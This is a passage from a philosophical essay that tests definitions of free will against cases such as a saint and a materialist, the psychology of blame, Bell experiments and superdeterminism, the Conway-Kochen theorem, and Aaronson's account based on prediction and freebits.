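In their 2014 paper Nayakar and Srikanth tried to put a number on the free will that an agent shows in a particular choice. They renamed the two influences Understanding and Nature. If Understanding advises giving, it is the pair U = (1, 0). Nature urges keeping with strength ν, so it is N = (1 − ν, ν), where ν is the probability that the agent would keep the money if drives alone decided. A freedom parameter φ now does the work of α, and the actual choice is

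C = φU + (1 − φ)N.

They define the amount of free will as

Φ = (C·U) |U − N|.

The first factor, C·U, is the chance that the agent does what Understanding advises. From the formula for C, it equals φ + (1 − φ)(1 − ν), which simplifies to 1 − ν + φν. The second factor is the distance between Understanding and Nature, and here it measures how strong the temptation is. It is half the sum of the differences between their entries, which comes to ν. Therefore

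Φ = ν(1 − ν + φν).

Suppose someone's drives would lead them to keep the money 80 per cent of the time, so ν = 0.8. The table gives Φ for three values of φ, along with the result of a different formula that Nayakar and Srikanth print.

| Freedom parameter φ | Chance of giving | Φ from the definition | Φ from the printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.5 |

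Their printed formula is

Φ = (φ/2)(φ + (1 − φ)(1 − ν)) |1 − 2φ|,

and it does not follow from the definition. The middle factor is C·U, as it should be. But the other two factors contain φ, and they would have to come from the distance between U and N, neither of which depends on φ. The results are also strange. Someone with half the maximum freedom scores no more than someone with none, and a fully free agent scores 0.5 even if there is no temptation at all. Since Nayakar and Srikanth describe Φ as freedom expressed in a conflict between Understanding and Nature, the formula is probably a slip, and it is fairer to judge the definition.

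The definition has problems of its own, because an agent with no freedom can score higher than a fully free one. An agent with φ = 0 has no freedom and does whatever its drives produce, yet it scores 0.16 in the table. Its drives happen to produce the advised act one time in five, and these acts count toward the score. With evenly balanced drives, the score rises to 0.25. A fully free agent facing a weak temptation of ν = 0.1 scores only 0.10.

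One could fix this by measuring how far the agent's choice departs from what drives alone would have produced. That distance, between C and N, is φν, which is zero when φ is zero and 0.8 for the fully free agent in the table. This score rises with the agent's freedom and with the strength of the temptation, as Nayakar and Srikanth seem to have wanted.

Under either version, however, a saint who feels no temptation scores zero, while a saint who longs to keep the money but gives it away scores far higher. Aristotle would have ranked them the other way round, since he thought it better to have no bad appetites than to have them and resist. Nayakar and Srikanth could answer that φ is the freedom the agent has and Φ is only the part of it that shows. An untempted saint would then be like a strong man with nothing to lift. This distinction is sensible, but it means that the score shows only who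 has had occasion to struggle, not who is free.

The saint also scores higher for a questionable reason, which is that the example assumes people's drives are mostly selfish. If ν stays at 0.8 and both people have full freedom, but the materialist's Understanding advises keeping, his drives already agree with it most of the time. The distance between U and N is then only 0.2, so he scores 0.20 against the saint's 0.80, even though they have the same power over their drives. In a population of naturally generous people, the determined miser would get the higher score.

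### Could the materialist have been generous?

In *Asymmetrical freedom*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (1980) argues that the freedom required for moral responsibility differs between good and bad acts, and that this difference doesn't depend on struggle. On her view, someone who does the right thing for the right reasons is free in this sense even if they couldn't have done anything else, but someone who does wrong is free only if they could have done otherwise.

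Wolf developed the view in her book *Freedom within Reason*, which Fischer and Ravizza (1992) discuss at length in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*. Her central case is a woman who sees a child drowning and dives in without stopping to deliberate. Given her character, she could not have stayed on the beach. Wolf sees no reason to withhold praise, because it was the woman's excellent grasp of the situation and the strength of her moral commitment that made staying impossible. A person whose deprived childhood has left him unable to do the right thing for the right reasons also cannot act otherwise, but we hesitate to blame him. Wolf concludes that responsibility requires the ability to act on good reasons. The rescuer has this ability, since she is using it. She cannot act against good reasons, but Wolf doubts that anyone has cause to want that ability.

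If nothing else was possible for either the saint or the materialist, Wolf's view therefore supports the intuition that only the saint is free. But predictability doesn't show that nothing else was possible. The materialist may be unable to recognize other people's needs, or he may recognize them, be able to help, and choose not to. An observer couldn't tell which from his behavior. On Wolf's view, in the second case he is as responsible for his meanness as the saint is for her generosity.

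Fischer and Ravizza deny the asymmetry. They adapt a type of example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a safeguard makes an act inevitable but never operates. In their version of the rescue, Martha sees a struggling child and saves him. If she had considered walking on, irresistible guilt would have made her save him anyway. She deserves praise although she could not have done otherwise. In the matching case, Joe has decided to push a child off a pier. His accomplice Max, afraid that Joe may waver, has secretly put a device in Joe's brain that would force him to go through with it. Joe never wavers, so the device does nothing. He could not have done otherwise, yet he seems fully to blame.

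Wolf could reply that her claim concerns people whose own psychology leaves them no alternative, whereas Joe has none because of Max's machine. Fischer and Ravizza therefore change the story so that Max implants an irresistible desire, which would take over only if Joe began to hesitate. Joe still seems blameworthy. They admit that their objection does not rule out a weaker asymmetry, limited to cases where whatever makes the act inevitable actually causes it. The saint and a materialist who is blind to others' needs would be such cases, so the objection weakens Wolf's general principle more than her verdict on this pair.

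Their other worry is more troublesome, because on Wolf's view blame still requires that the wrongdoer could have done otherwise. If determinism is true and the consequence argument is sound, nobody ever could have, so people would deserve praise for their good acts but no blame for their bad ones. Wolf hopes to avoid this by arguing that the relevant ability is psychological and compatible with determinism, but that requires an answer to the consequence argument.

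A different objection starts from a wholehearted egoist. He has thought about how to live, believes that only his own interests matter, and acts on that belief willingly and without regret. No drive overpowers him and nobody manipulates him. If freedom means living by one's own values, he is as free as the saint, even if we dislike how he uses his freedom. Wolf calls an account of this type the Real Self View and objects that people can have fully developed values without being responsible for them, for example if the values result from psychological conditioning or a terrible childhood. That is true of some egoists. But a saint's values may also come from an upbringing that she didn't choose, and Wolf still considers the saint responsible.

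Wolf distinguishes the saint from the materialist by saying that the saint's values are right. She accepts that her account needs some objective standard of better and worse values, which she considers a weak assumption. It is a much larger one for anyone who wants a physical definition of free will. In their 2010 paper, Nayakar and Srikanth introduced a function that takes a description of an action and returns "good" or "bad". A computer could evaluate the function once somebody had written it. But a different function would return "good" for keeping the money, and we could not tell from the laws of physics which was correct.

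### Do people call the saint free because they approve?

Nayakar and Srikanth cite no survey to show that other people share their intuition about the saint. Several psychological findings on how moral judgement affects opinions about free will point the other way. Clark, Luguri and colleagues (2014), in *Free to punish*, tested in five studies whether people believe in free will partly because they want to hold others morally responsible. Reading or hearing about someone's wrongdoing led participants to think that the wrongdoer had acted more freely, and also seemed to strengthen their belief in free will generally. The closest comparison to the saint and the materialist is in Clark's doctoral dissertation, *A motivated account of free will belief*, where participants rated morally bad historical figures as having had more freedom of choice in their lives than morally good ones.

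In *Are morally good actions ever free?*, Clark, Shniderman and colleagues (2018) gave 175 students one of three short news stories about expensive lasers at a children's cancer hospital, in which a thief stole the lasers, an administrator bought them or a donor gave them. The students then rated from 1 to 7 how far the person had acted of his own free will. The thief averaged 6.05, the donor 5.71 and the administrator 4.56. The gap between thief and donor could easily have been due to chance in a study of this size. When the researchers pooled this study with three others, they found that participants rated bad acts slightly freer than good ones, with a correlation of 0.14.

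The thief and the donor both seemed much freer than the administrator. Approval can't be the whole reason, since nobody approved of the thief. Clark and colleagues suggest that the wish to blame or praise makes an act look freer. Their statistics fit this, but they acknowledge that the statistics fit equally well if people first judge the act free and then blame or praise it. The administrator may also have seemed less free because buying equipment is part of his job, so he was doing what his employer expected.

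Monroe and Ysidron (2019) propose an explanation along those lines. They repeated the 2014 work in three experiments, two of them exact replications, and found no sign that witnessing immoral behaviour strengthens people's general belief in free will. But they confirmed that people ascribe more free will to someone who behaves badly than to someone who does nothing remarkable. In a fourth experiment, they found the same for people who behaved unusually well or just oddly. They suggest that when observers see someone depart from a norm, they infer a strong desire behind the act and treat acting on that desire despite the norm as an exercise of free will.

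Clark, Winegard and Shariff replied in *Motivated Free Will Belief* (2021) with 14 new studies of 4,014 people and a statistical summary of the existing results. Across 22 results, the correlation between immorality and the free will people ascribe to a particular agent was 0.25, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in their answers. For general belief in free will, the correlation was 0.13 across 27 results, which accounts for less than 2 per cent. The first effect looks real but modest, and both sides find it. The second is so small that Monroe and Ysidron could easily have missed it, and Clark, Winegard and Shariff themselves describe the evidence as not decisive.

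We can't yet conclude that Nayakar and Srikanth have the common intuition backwards. In one of the dissertation studies, the effect of wrongdoing appeared only when the act victimised morally good people. A materialist who walks past a beggar is not stealing, and he hardly victimises anyone by keeping his own money. On Monroe and Ysidron's account, the saint may even be judged freer, because most people walk past beggars on most days and the saint does something unexpected. Clark and colleagues also found in 2018 that people ascribe more free will to a good act when they think it took willpower. That fits Nayakar and Srikanth's 2014 model, in which resisting temptation raises the score. However, participants in these experiments did not have to compare two people whose choices were equally certain.

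Other research suggests that the saint may seem freer because people tend to believe that everyone has a "true self", the deepest and most authentic part of the person, and that it is good. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated two earlier studies of this belief with 803 Americans. Participants read about people who had changed for the better or the worse, for instance in how they treated their children or ran their businesses, and about neutral changes such as switching between a PC and a Mac. They then rated how true each changed person was to the deepest part of their being. On a nine-point scale, changes for the better averaged 6.81, neutral changes 5.74 and changes for the worse 5.23. Asked directly, participants rated the average person's true self at 72 out of 100 for being good and 27 for being bad.

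The belief that everyone is good deep down is widespread. De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues (2017), in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures*, found it even among people with a low opinion of humanity. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, use it to explain why people's moral opinions influence their judgements about what someone values and whether that person has shown weakness of will. If we share this belief, a generous act looks like the saint's own doing, while a selfish one looks like something that has overcome the materialist. Nayakar and Srikanth build a similar assumption into their 2014 model. They assign morality and compassion to the agent's Understanding and the rest to Nature, although compassion may be as instinctive as greed.

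Whether a change reveals the true self also depends on who is judging. Lee and Feldman asked about changes that appeal to liberals, such as from greed to generosity, and changes that appeal to conservatives, such as from atheism to religion. Liberals rated the liberal changes 6.11 on average and the conservative ones 4.89, while conservatives rated the conservative changes 6.63 and the liberal ones 5.57. If freedom meant acting from the true self as observers see it, one observer might consider a banker who gave up his career to preach free, and another might consider the same man controlled by something. Nayakar and Srikanth could avoid this by letting each agent's own understanding guide him, whatever it recommends. But then a materialist who believes in what he is doing can be just as free as the saint.

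## Is a free choice one that does not depend on the past?

Physicists who write about free choice usually ask whether a choice is statistically independent of certain earlier facts, so that knowing those facts would not help predict it. They usually don't consider the person's character or motives. *The super-indeterminism in orthodox quantum mechanics* (Walleczek, 2016) quotes a version of this criterion from the physicists Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner, who call a choice free if it is correlated only with things it could have caused. Physicists need an assumption of this kind to interpret experiments on pairs of distant particles.

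### A Bell experiment

In a Bell experiment, a source sends one particle of each pair to Alice and the other to Bob, who work far apart. Alice puts her detector in one of two settings, x or x′, and Bob puts his in y or y′. Each detector then gives an outcome of +1 or −1. After many pairs, Alice and Bob multiply their two outcomes for each pair and average the products separately for each combination of settings. The average for settings x and y, written E(x,y), is +1 if their outcomes always agree and −1 if they always disagree.

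Suppose each pair leaves the source with hidden properties, written λ, that fix its outcome for every setting. Suppose also that Alice's outcome doesn't depend on Bob's setting, or his on hers. Each pair then carries four answers, A and A′ for Alice's two settings and B and B′ for Bob's. They satisfy

AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

Since B and B′ are each +1 or −1, one bracket is zero and the other is +2 or −2. The whole expression is therefore +2 or −2 for every pair, and its average can't exceed 2:

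E(x,y) + E(x,y′) + E(x′,y) − E(x′,y′) ≤ 2.

Quantum mechanics predicts values up to 2√2, or about 2.83, and experiments have repeatedly found values above the limit of 2. So at least one of the assumptions behind that limit is false.

One of those assumptions is easy to miss. Alice and Bob can measure each pair at only one combination of settings, so the four averages come from four different batches of pairs. The argument works only if all four batches contain the same mix of hidden properties. This is measurement independence:

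ρ(λ | settings) = ρ(λ).

Here ρ(λ) is how often the properties λ occur among all the pairs, and ρ(λ | settings) is how often they occur among the pairs that Alice and Bob measure at particular settings. By Bayes' theorem, the condition also means that knowing λ would not help anyone predict the settings, which is why physicists often call it the free choice assumption.

*From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (Waegell and McQueen, 2025) treats measurement independence as a case of ordinary sampling. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* polled 2.4 million American voters, most of them wealthy, and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the presidential election, which he won easily. A better pollster could have found a more representative sample. But if measurement independence fails, Alice and Bob get unrepresentative batches even when they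 sample as well as anyone could. Bell called theories with this feature "superdeterministic".

### How much independence would have to go?

Hall (2010) shows in *Local deterministic model of singlet state correlations* how biased batches can make the argument fail. The table gives a simple case of his model, with four equally common kinds of pair.

| A | A′ | B | B′ | Settings at which this kind never occurs |
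|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | x′ and y′ |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | x′ and y |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | x and y′ |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | x and y |

At x and y, only the first three kinds occur, and in all of them Alice's and Bob's outcomes agree. They also agree at x and y′ and at x′ and y, but they always disagree at x′ and y′. The sum is therefore 4, which is more than even quantum mechanics allows. Every pair's outcomes are fixed in advance, and nothing passes between the laboratories. The sum reaches 4 because each kind of pair never occurs with the one combination of settings at which its outcomes would break this pattern.

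Hall measures independence by comparing the mix of hidden properties at different settings. Let M be the largest total difference between the mixes at any two combinations of settings. It runs from 0, when the mixes are identical, to 2, when they have nothing in common. The remaining fraction of independence is

F = 1 − M/2.

The model in the table has F = 2/3. Hall can reproduce all the quantum correlations of two particles in a singlet state, the standard example of entanglement, by giving up only about 14 per cent of measurement independence. Suppose someone knew a pair's hidden properties and had to guess which of two equally likely combinations of settings Alice and Bob had used. With a 14 per cent loss, that person would be right at most 57 per cent of the time, instead of 50. Measured as mutual information, the loss needed is less than 1/15 of a bit, according to Hall (2015) in *The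 significance of measurement independence for Bell inequalities and locality*. A model that keeps both determinism and measurement independence needs a full bit of communication between the two sides.

These figures show how small the correlation could be, but not how likely it is. The correlation would have to take the same precise form whether a person, a computer or a distant star determined the settings.

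It is also unclear whether such a correlation would make Alice less free. In Waegell (2026), *On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality*, the threat is that an agent may believe a setting is open when the hidden properties have ruled it out. Waegell and McQueen add that Alice may be wrong to think she could have measured the same pair differently. On some compatibilist views that restricts her freedom, but on others it doesn't matter as long as her choice comes from desires she endorses. Hall replies that people can't change the total energy of a system either, and nobody considers that a loss of free will. But energy conservation lets Alice turn her dial either way. The model in the table is more restrictive, because when the first kind of pair arrives, she can choose x′ only if Bob doesn't choose y′.

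### Bell's free variables and 't Hooft's initial states

In 1976 Bell suggested that the settings were free if Alice and Bob's shared past did not determine them. He soon conceded that this condition was too weak to prove his theorem. A setting can be undetermined and still be correlated with the hidden properties, just as Ted may be more likely to have a beer when he is thirsty without being certain to have one. Bell then proposed that free variables "have implications only in their future light cones", the region that a signal no faster than light could reach from them. On this view, the position of Alice's dial gives no information about anything that happened before she set it.

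In practice, Bell required only variables that were free enough for the experiment, and he expected that a computer running a deterministic program could supply them. Suppose Ted sets Alice's dial by reading off the digits of π, with x for odd digits and x′ for even ones. Every digit was fixed before he was born, but we have no reason to expect the digits to match the properties of the particles. Waegell likewise allows two things to be independent in a deterministic world, even if they have common causes.

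Walleczek concludes from such remarks that Bell was a compatibilist about free will, but the evidence is weak. The remarks show that Bell thought deterministic machines could choose settings well enough, which leaves open whether a person who works deterministically chooses freely.

The physicist Gerard 't Hooft rejects the usual assumption of free choice. He argues that in a deterministic world, nobody can change the present without changing the past. In *On the Free-Will Postulate in Quantum Mechanics*, he imagines the planet Mercury "detecting" Pluto. If Mercury were somewhere else in its orbit, the whole history of the solar system would have to be different, including the motion of Pluto. In the same way, if Alice had chosen another setting, the past would have been different, and the particle on its way to her might have been different too.

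't Hooft proposes a different requirement, the "unconstrained initial state", under which a theory must give a credible account of what would happen from any starting conditions. He presents this as a modified free will axiom, with the advantage that it is consistent with determinism. But this freedom belongs to the physicist who tests the theory, and it doesn't establish whether the people the theory describes are free. Newton's theory of the planets meets the requirement because an astronomer can use it to calculate Mercury's path from any starting point, even though Mercury cannot choose its path.

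The planetary example also proves less than 't Hooft needs. It shows that a different setting requires a different past, but not that the difference would affect the particles in exactly the way that would produce the quantum correlations. Ted's digits of π also have a past, and that doesn't establish such an effect either. 't Hooft's later book, *The Cellular Automaton Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2014), adds that the microscopic laws would allow the starting state in which only the setting differs, but that this state would be thermodynamically much less probable. That might explain why such states don't occur, but his own axiom still requires a prediction for them.

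### Do particles have free will?

The free will theorem of John Conway and Simon Kochen uses a different pair of particles and no probabilities. It rests on three assumptions about physics.

- **SPIN.** For a certain type of particle, physicists can measure the square of its spin in any direction, and the result is always 0 or 1. Measurements in three perpendicular directions always give two 1s and one 0.
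- **TWIN.** Physicists can prepare two such particles so that they give the same result whenever Alice and Bob measure them in the same direction.
- **FIN.** There is a finite limit to how fast information can travel.

*The Free Will Theorem* (Conway and Kochen, 2006) also assumes that the experimenters can choose their directions freely, meaning that their choices are not a function of the information available to them. *The Strong Free Will Theorem* (Conway and Kochen, 2008) replaces FIN and this assumption with a single one, MIN, which applies when the two measurements are too far apart in space and too close together in time for light to pass between them. Under MIN, Alice and Bob can choose independently of each other, and neither particle's response depends on the choice at the other end.

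Suppose the past, together with the choice of directions, did fix each response. Bob can choose any of 33 directions, so his particle must have a fixed response for each. These responses can't depend on Alice's choice. By TWIN, Alice's particle must give the same responses, and by SPIN they must include two 1s and one 0 in every perpendicular triple she might measure. But Kochen and Ernst Specker proved in 1967 that for some sets of directions no such list of responses exists. So the past can't fix the particles' responses.

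A similar proof by Nayakar and Srikanth shows more simply how a list of answers can be impossible. In their version, Alice can make nine measurements, each with four possible results. Exactly one of the four must get the value 1, and the others get 0. There are 18 results, and each belongs to two of the nine measurements. Adding up the values measurement by measurement gives 9, an odd number. But this sum counts each result's value twice, so it must be even.

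The theorem is therefore that if the experimenters' choices are not a function of the past, neither are the particles' responses. *Constraints on determinism* (2014) restates it as a conflict between determinism, free settings, the independence of each outcome from the distant setting, and the results that quantum mechanics predicts. One can keep determinism by giving up free settings. Conway and Kochen admit that this is logically possible, since our lives could be like the second showing of a film, whose events can no longer change. But they think science would be hard to take seriously if nature controlled the choice of every experiment. Hall reports that a deterministic model can reproduce the correlations in their theorem while keeping 95 per cent of measurement independence, so making the settings slightly less free would be enough to avoid their conclusion.

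Conway and Kochen call the particles' responses free will because the theorem gives particles "exactly the same kind of freedom" that it assumes for experimenters. This is correct on their definition, but the proof assumes only one thing about Alice, that the past does not fix her choice of directions. She need not understand the experiment or prefer one direction to another, and she could even have chosen by accident. Particles meet the definition because it leaves out everything that would make the choice Alice's own.

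Nayakar and Srikanth (2010) make this objection. They say the particle has freedom but no control, and call this "zeroth-order" free will, which is just randomness. In their account, human agents have "first-order" free will because their minds can also influence the outcome. They imagine graduate students whose choice of settings is affected by criticism of their earlier work or by plans for a mountaineering weekend. A statistician might detect any pattern these influences left in the settings. But such a pattern would tie the settings to the students' earlier states of mind, so evidence of control would also be evidence against complete independence from the past.

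Conway and Kochen deny that the particles' responses are merely random. A source could draw ordinary random numbers in advance and give them to both particles, but the responses would then be a function of earlier information, which the theorem rules out. Entangled particles do differ from tossed coins in this way, but the difference concerns how the two responses are linked and gives neither particle any control over its own response. Conway and Kochen also suggest that most of the particles' decisions cancel out and that human brains prevent some of this cancellation to produce our free will, but they don't explain how.

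Others accept that small physical systems can have free will and try to measure it. *Quantum propensities in the brain cortex and free will* (Georgiev, 2021) defines free will as "the inherent capacity of physical systems to make genuine choices" and measures it as the entropy of the options' probabilities under the laws of physics. By this measure, a choice between vanilla and chocolate ice cream with probabilities of 75% and 25% has about 0.8 bits of free will. Georgiev also applies the measure to synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. A synapse in the cortex that releases its chemical messenger with a probability of 0.35 has 0.934 bits of free will each time a signal arrives.

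This gives a consistent answer to the complaint about control, because Georgiev lets desires influence the probabilities. But the stronger the influence, the lower the score. By this measure, a saint who is certain to give has no free will, while a synapse has nearly a full bit. Georgiev introduces the measure for conscious agents, which would exclude a radium atom if atoms are not conscious. But the formula itself gives a full bit to an atom with an even chance of decaying in the next hour, the same score as a person equally likely to choose either of two flavours.

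### Volunteers and quasars

Experimenters have tried to make measurement independence as credible as possible by choosing the settings in very different ways. For *Challenging local realism with human choices* (BIG Bell Test Collaboration, 2018), about 100,000 volunteers played an online video game that rewarded fast and unpredictable choices. They produced 97,347,490 zeros and ones, which 12 laboratories on five continents used to choose the settings in 13 experiments on photons, single atoms, clouds of atoms and superconducting devices. The results contradicted the combined view that signals never travel faster than light and that objects have their properties whether or not anyone observes them.

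People are poor at producing random sequences. A player who tends to follow a 0 with a 1 is partly predictable, but this undermines the test only if the hidden properties of the particles follow the same pattern. Timing is a bigger difficulty. Conway and Kochen note that a human decision takes at least a tenth of a second, in which light travels almost 20,000 miles. No two laboratories on Earth are that far apart, so an influence moving at the speed of light could in principle carry information about the choice from one side to the other before the measurements were over. In their own thought experiment, Conway and Kochen put one experimenter on Earth and the other on Mars.

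Light from distant galaxies avoids this difficulty. *Cosmic Bell Test using Random Measurement Settings from High-Redshift Quasars* (2018) describes an experiment in the Canary Islands with entangled photons and two large telescopes. Each telescope collected light from a different quasar, the bright centre of a remote galaxy, and the colour of that light selected the measurement setting on that side. The results exceeded Bell's limit by 9.3 standard deviations. Any ordinary influence that matched the settings to the photons would have had to act at least 7.8 billion years ago, unless something interfered with the quasar light on its way or the detectors caught an unrepresentative sample of photons.

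Neither experiment can rule out superdeterminism, because a correlation could go back to the beginning of the universe. Hall argues that no experiment could settle the question. The hidden properties are inaccessible, so a theorist can describe a correlation that fits whatever settings the experimenters choose. The experiments can still make the required coincidence look stranger, because the same correlation would have to cover both the choices of 100,000 players and the colours of ancient light.

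In these experiments, the players' choices and the quasars' light both supply the independence that Bell's argument needs, though a quasar has no preference between settings. The philosopher of physics Valia Allori, whom Waegell and McQueen quote, concludes from the use of automatic devices that free will has no importance here. Waegell and McQueen object that determinism can also be defined without mentioning people, yet it still matters to free will. They are right that a free person might need independence, but independence can't be enough for free will, since a quasar has it too.

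### Independent of which facts?

Whether a choice counts as independent depends on which earlier facts it must be independent of. Bell's argument requires only that the settings be independent of the particles. Conway and Kochen require that the whole past not determine the choice, while Colbeck and Renner allow no correlation with anything the choice could not have caused. The table applies these conditions to three cases, assuming that the decay is truly random and that Ted's thirst gives him a 64 per cent chance of fetching a beer.

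| Case | Independent of the particles | Not fixed by the past | Correlated with nothing earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings from the digits of π | Yes | No | No |
| Moment at which a radium atom decays | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ted's decision to fetch a beer | Yes | Yes | No |

The atom meets every condition, but Ted fails the strictest one because his decision is related to his thirst. If Ted's intention comes before his act and the act is independent of everything before it, then the mutual information I(X;W) in the earlier formula is zero and he has no control. One could instead apply the condition to the intention and let the act follow from it, but the intention would then be unrelated to anything Ted had previously wanted, as with Hobart's demon.

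So the definition fails the requirement to exclude noise, and noise meets its stricter versions more easily than people do. It doesn't exclude compulsion either. Ted the alcoholic walks to the fridge against his will, but his act counts as free because his craving has no connection with Alice's photons. Requiring that the past should not fix his act would exclude him only if the craving made the act certain, so he would still count as free if he had a 1 per cent chance of staying on the sofa.

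The definition treats the saint and the materialist alike. Both choose freely relative to the photons, but if their characters make their choices certain, neither chooses freely relative to the whole past. This gives a reason for treating them alike, which is enough to meet the third requirement, but the reason is unrelated to why anyone might think them different.

Defining a free choice as one independent of the past does better on testability. An experimenter can check whether measurement settings correlate with the weather, the voltage or anything else that instruments can record, and a correlation would count against independence. These checks can't cover hidden properties. A choice can also pass them without being unpredictable in Aaronson's stronger sense, which requires that nobody could even assign it reliable probabilities.

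The definition also reflects many people's fear that the distant past controls what they do. Scientists have a more specific concern. The physicist Anton Zeilinger, quoted in *A Deterministic Model of Free Will*, warns that if nature could determine the questions we ask in an experiment, we could form a false picture of the world. Measurement independence guards against this, and random number generators can provide that independence as well as people can. *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* even argues that people could keep their free will if measurement independence failed.

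## Is a free choice one that nobody could predict?

Aaronson splits free will into two parts. The first is that a choice is "willed by you", which he sets aside as untestable. The second is that the choice is "free", which he thinks scientists can study if it means that nobody could predict the choice, however advanced their technology. He looks for a stronger kind of unpredictability than that of a radium atom. The atom's decay is independent of everything that happened earlier, but physicists can still state the odds that it will decay within the next hour.

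Aaronson regards unpredictability as necessary for free will but not sufficient. Even the claim that it is necessary is controversial. List's friends know he will order a soft drink, for example, and he sees no loss of freedom in that. Aaronson therefore distinguishes two kinds of compatibilist. Weak compatibilists hold that a person can be free in a world that runs on impersonal laws. Strong compatibilists hold that the person would still be free even if a machine predicted all their future choices and they could check the predictions afterwards. Aaronson's view is compatible with the weak position but not the strong one. If such a machine existed, he says, we might as well admit that we fully understand what makes the person act as they do.

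### Why ordinary chance is not enough

Nobody knows whether the Dow Jones share index will end in an even digit three weeks from now, or whether humans will make contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation within 500 years. Almost everyone would put the probability of an even digit at one half, but there is no agreed way to choose a probability for contact. Economists call the second kind of ignorance Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in the 1920s.

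Programmers treat random numbers and user input differently. A program that fails only when its random number generator returns 3456 will rarely fail, but one that fails only when a user types 3456 may fail every day, because that may be the one number the user cares about. Aaronson thinks the standard dilemma about free will leaves out this difference. A choice could be undetermined without following any odds that someone could know.

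Aaronson also argues that ordinary randomness adds nothing to freedom. Suppose a robot gets its random numbers from radioactive decay, and an engineer replaces the decaying atoms with a computer simulation of them. It is hard to believe that the robot had free will before the change but not after. So Aaronson thinks that if a perfect forecast of Ted's choices would threaten Ted's freedom, perfectly accurate odds would threaten it just as much.

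Some people deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. They say that if Ted has to bet on contact with aliens, the odds he accepts will reveal a probability. Aaronson answers that a rational person may refuse both sides of a bet, and that two rational people may start from different probabilities with no basis for choosing between them. His definition doesn't depend on this dispute, because it requires only that no predictor could discover the right odds, whatever private odds people may have.

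### A contest between a person and a predictor

Aaronson presents the definition as a contest in which a machine watches a system, such as Ted, and then tries to predict its behaviour. Most of the clauses are meant to prevent either side from winning trivially.

| Clause | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The predictor may use only allowed interventions, such as interviews and brain scans. | It could shoot Ted and correctly predict that he will lie still. |
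| It receives a live copy of the main inputs to Ted's brain, including what he sees and hears and the hormones in his blood. | It could fail merely because it didn't know that his phone was about to ring. |
| It knows at the start only that Ted belongs to some reference class, such as human beings. | It could begin with a perfect copy of Ted. |
| It must forecast a fixed set of observable behaviours, such as his words and decisions. | Nobody could say what would count as success. |
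| It may give probabilities instead of definite answers. | A radium atom would count as free. |
| Enough data must bring those probabilities as close as anyone likes to the true ones. | It could answer "50/50" to every question. |

The first clause also lets us forbid replacing Ted's neurons with microchips. A machine might predict him easily afterwards, but that wouldn't show whether it could have predicted him before. The choice of which behaviours to predict matters less than one might expect. A machine that could forecast Ted's hand movements in every situation could also forecast his speech, because someone could ask him to translate everything he says into sign language.

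After watching Ted for a time t, the predictor states the probabilities of everything he might do later, given the inputs he will receive. Call these probabilities E, and let D be the ones that a being who knew the exact physical state of Ted and his surroundings would give. The predictor succeeds if

‖E − D‖ < ε

with a probability of at least 1 − δ, which allows for chance events in Ted's surroundings. The distance on the left is again half the sum of the differences. If the true chance of a beer is 64 per cent and the forecast is 60 per cent, the distance is 0.04. A class of systems is *mechanistic* if, for every ε and δ above zero, some predictor succeeds after some finite time. Otherwise it is *free*.

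Under this definition, thermostats, digital computers and radium atoms are all mechanistic. A computer is mechanistic even if it contains a quantum random number generator, because anyone who copied its memory could calculate the odds of each output. The definition therefore improves on those that require only independence from the past.

However, the definition does not limit how long the predictor can watch, so a class of systems would count as mechanistic even if prediction took 10¹⁰⁰ years of observation. Aaronson admits that the actual numbers matter. Few people would feel less free because a machine that had studied them for 20 years could predict what they would do in the next five seconds.

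This definition also classifies kinds of system rather than particular choices. If human beings are free in this sense, then the saint and the materialist are both free, even though the beggar can predict what each will do every morning. Ted the alcoholic would also be free, however strong his craving. This gives a reason to treat the saint and the materialist alike, but the definition does not take compulsion into account.

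Another difficulty concerns D, the true probabilities. A system can be free by this definition and still have definite probabilities, or even a completely determined future, that nobody inside the world could discover. Anyone persuaded by the consequence argument will say that this doesn't help Ted. Aaronson replies that this kind of determinism is too empty to threaten anyone. A believer could always claim that God has an encyclopedia listing every future event, and no discovery could count against it. That gives scientists a good reason to ignore such claims, but the consequence argument doesn't depend on whether anyone could predict what Ted does.

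### Details that nobody could copy

If the laws of physics give either certainty or exact probabilities, Knightian uncertainty must come from the initial conditions. In classical physics, a predictor could in principle measure those conditions to any precision without disturbing them. Quantum mechanics prevents this, because no physical process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state (the no-cloning theorem).

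Suppose a qubit, a system with two basic states, 0 and 1, has amplitudes of 0.6 for 0 and 0.8 for 1. A machine that copies each basic state correctly turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum processes are linear, meaning that they act on each part of a combination separately, so the machine would turn this qubit into a pair with amplitudes of 0.6 for 00 and 0.8 for 11. Two true copies would instead have amplitudes of 0.36 for 00, 0.48 for each of 01 and 10, and 0.64 for 11, so the machine has not copied the qubit.

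Aaronson suggests that some qubits, which he calls freebits, may have survived from the early universe without leaving any large-scale trace that a predictor could have read. A freebit might be a photon that strikes an electron in Ted's brain and shifts a few molecules near a sodium channel, one of the pores that control whether a neuron fires. The neuron fires, others follow, and Ted gets up. A predictor couldn't have measured the photon without possibly changing it, and no physical law would give the probabilities of its original state.

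His best candidate for a source of Knightian uncertainty is the cosmic microwave background, radiation that has crossed space since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. But the hot early universe may have wiped out any such uncertainty before the photons began to travel freely. A miner deep underground, shielded from the radiation, would also apparently lose this freedom while there. He therefore thinks the radiation could be only one part of the explanation.

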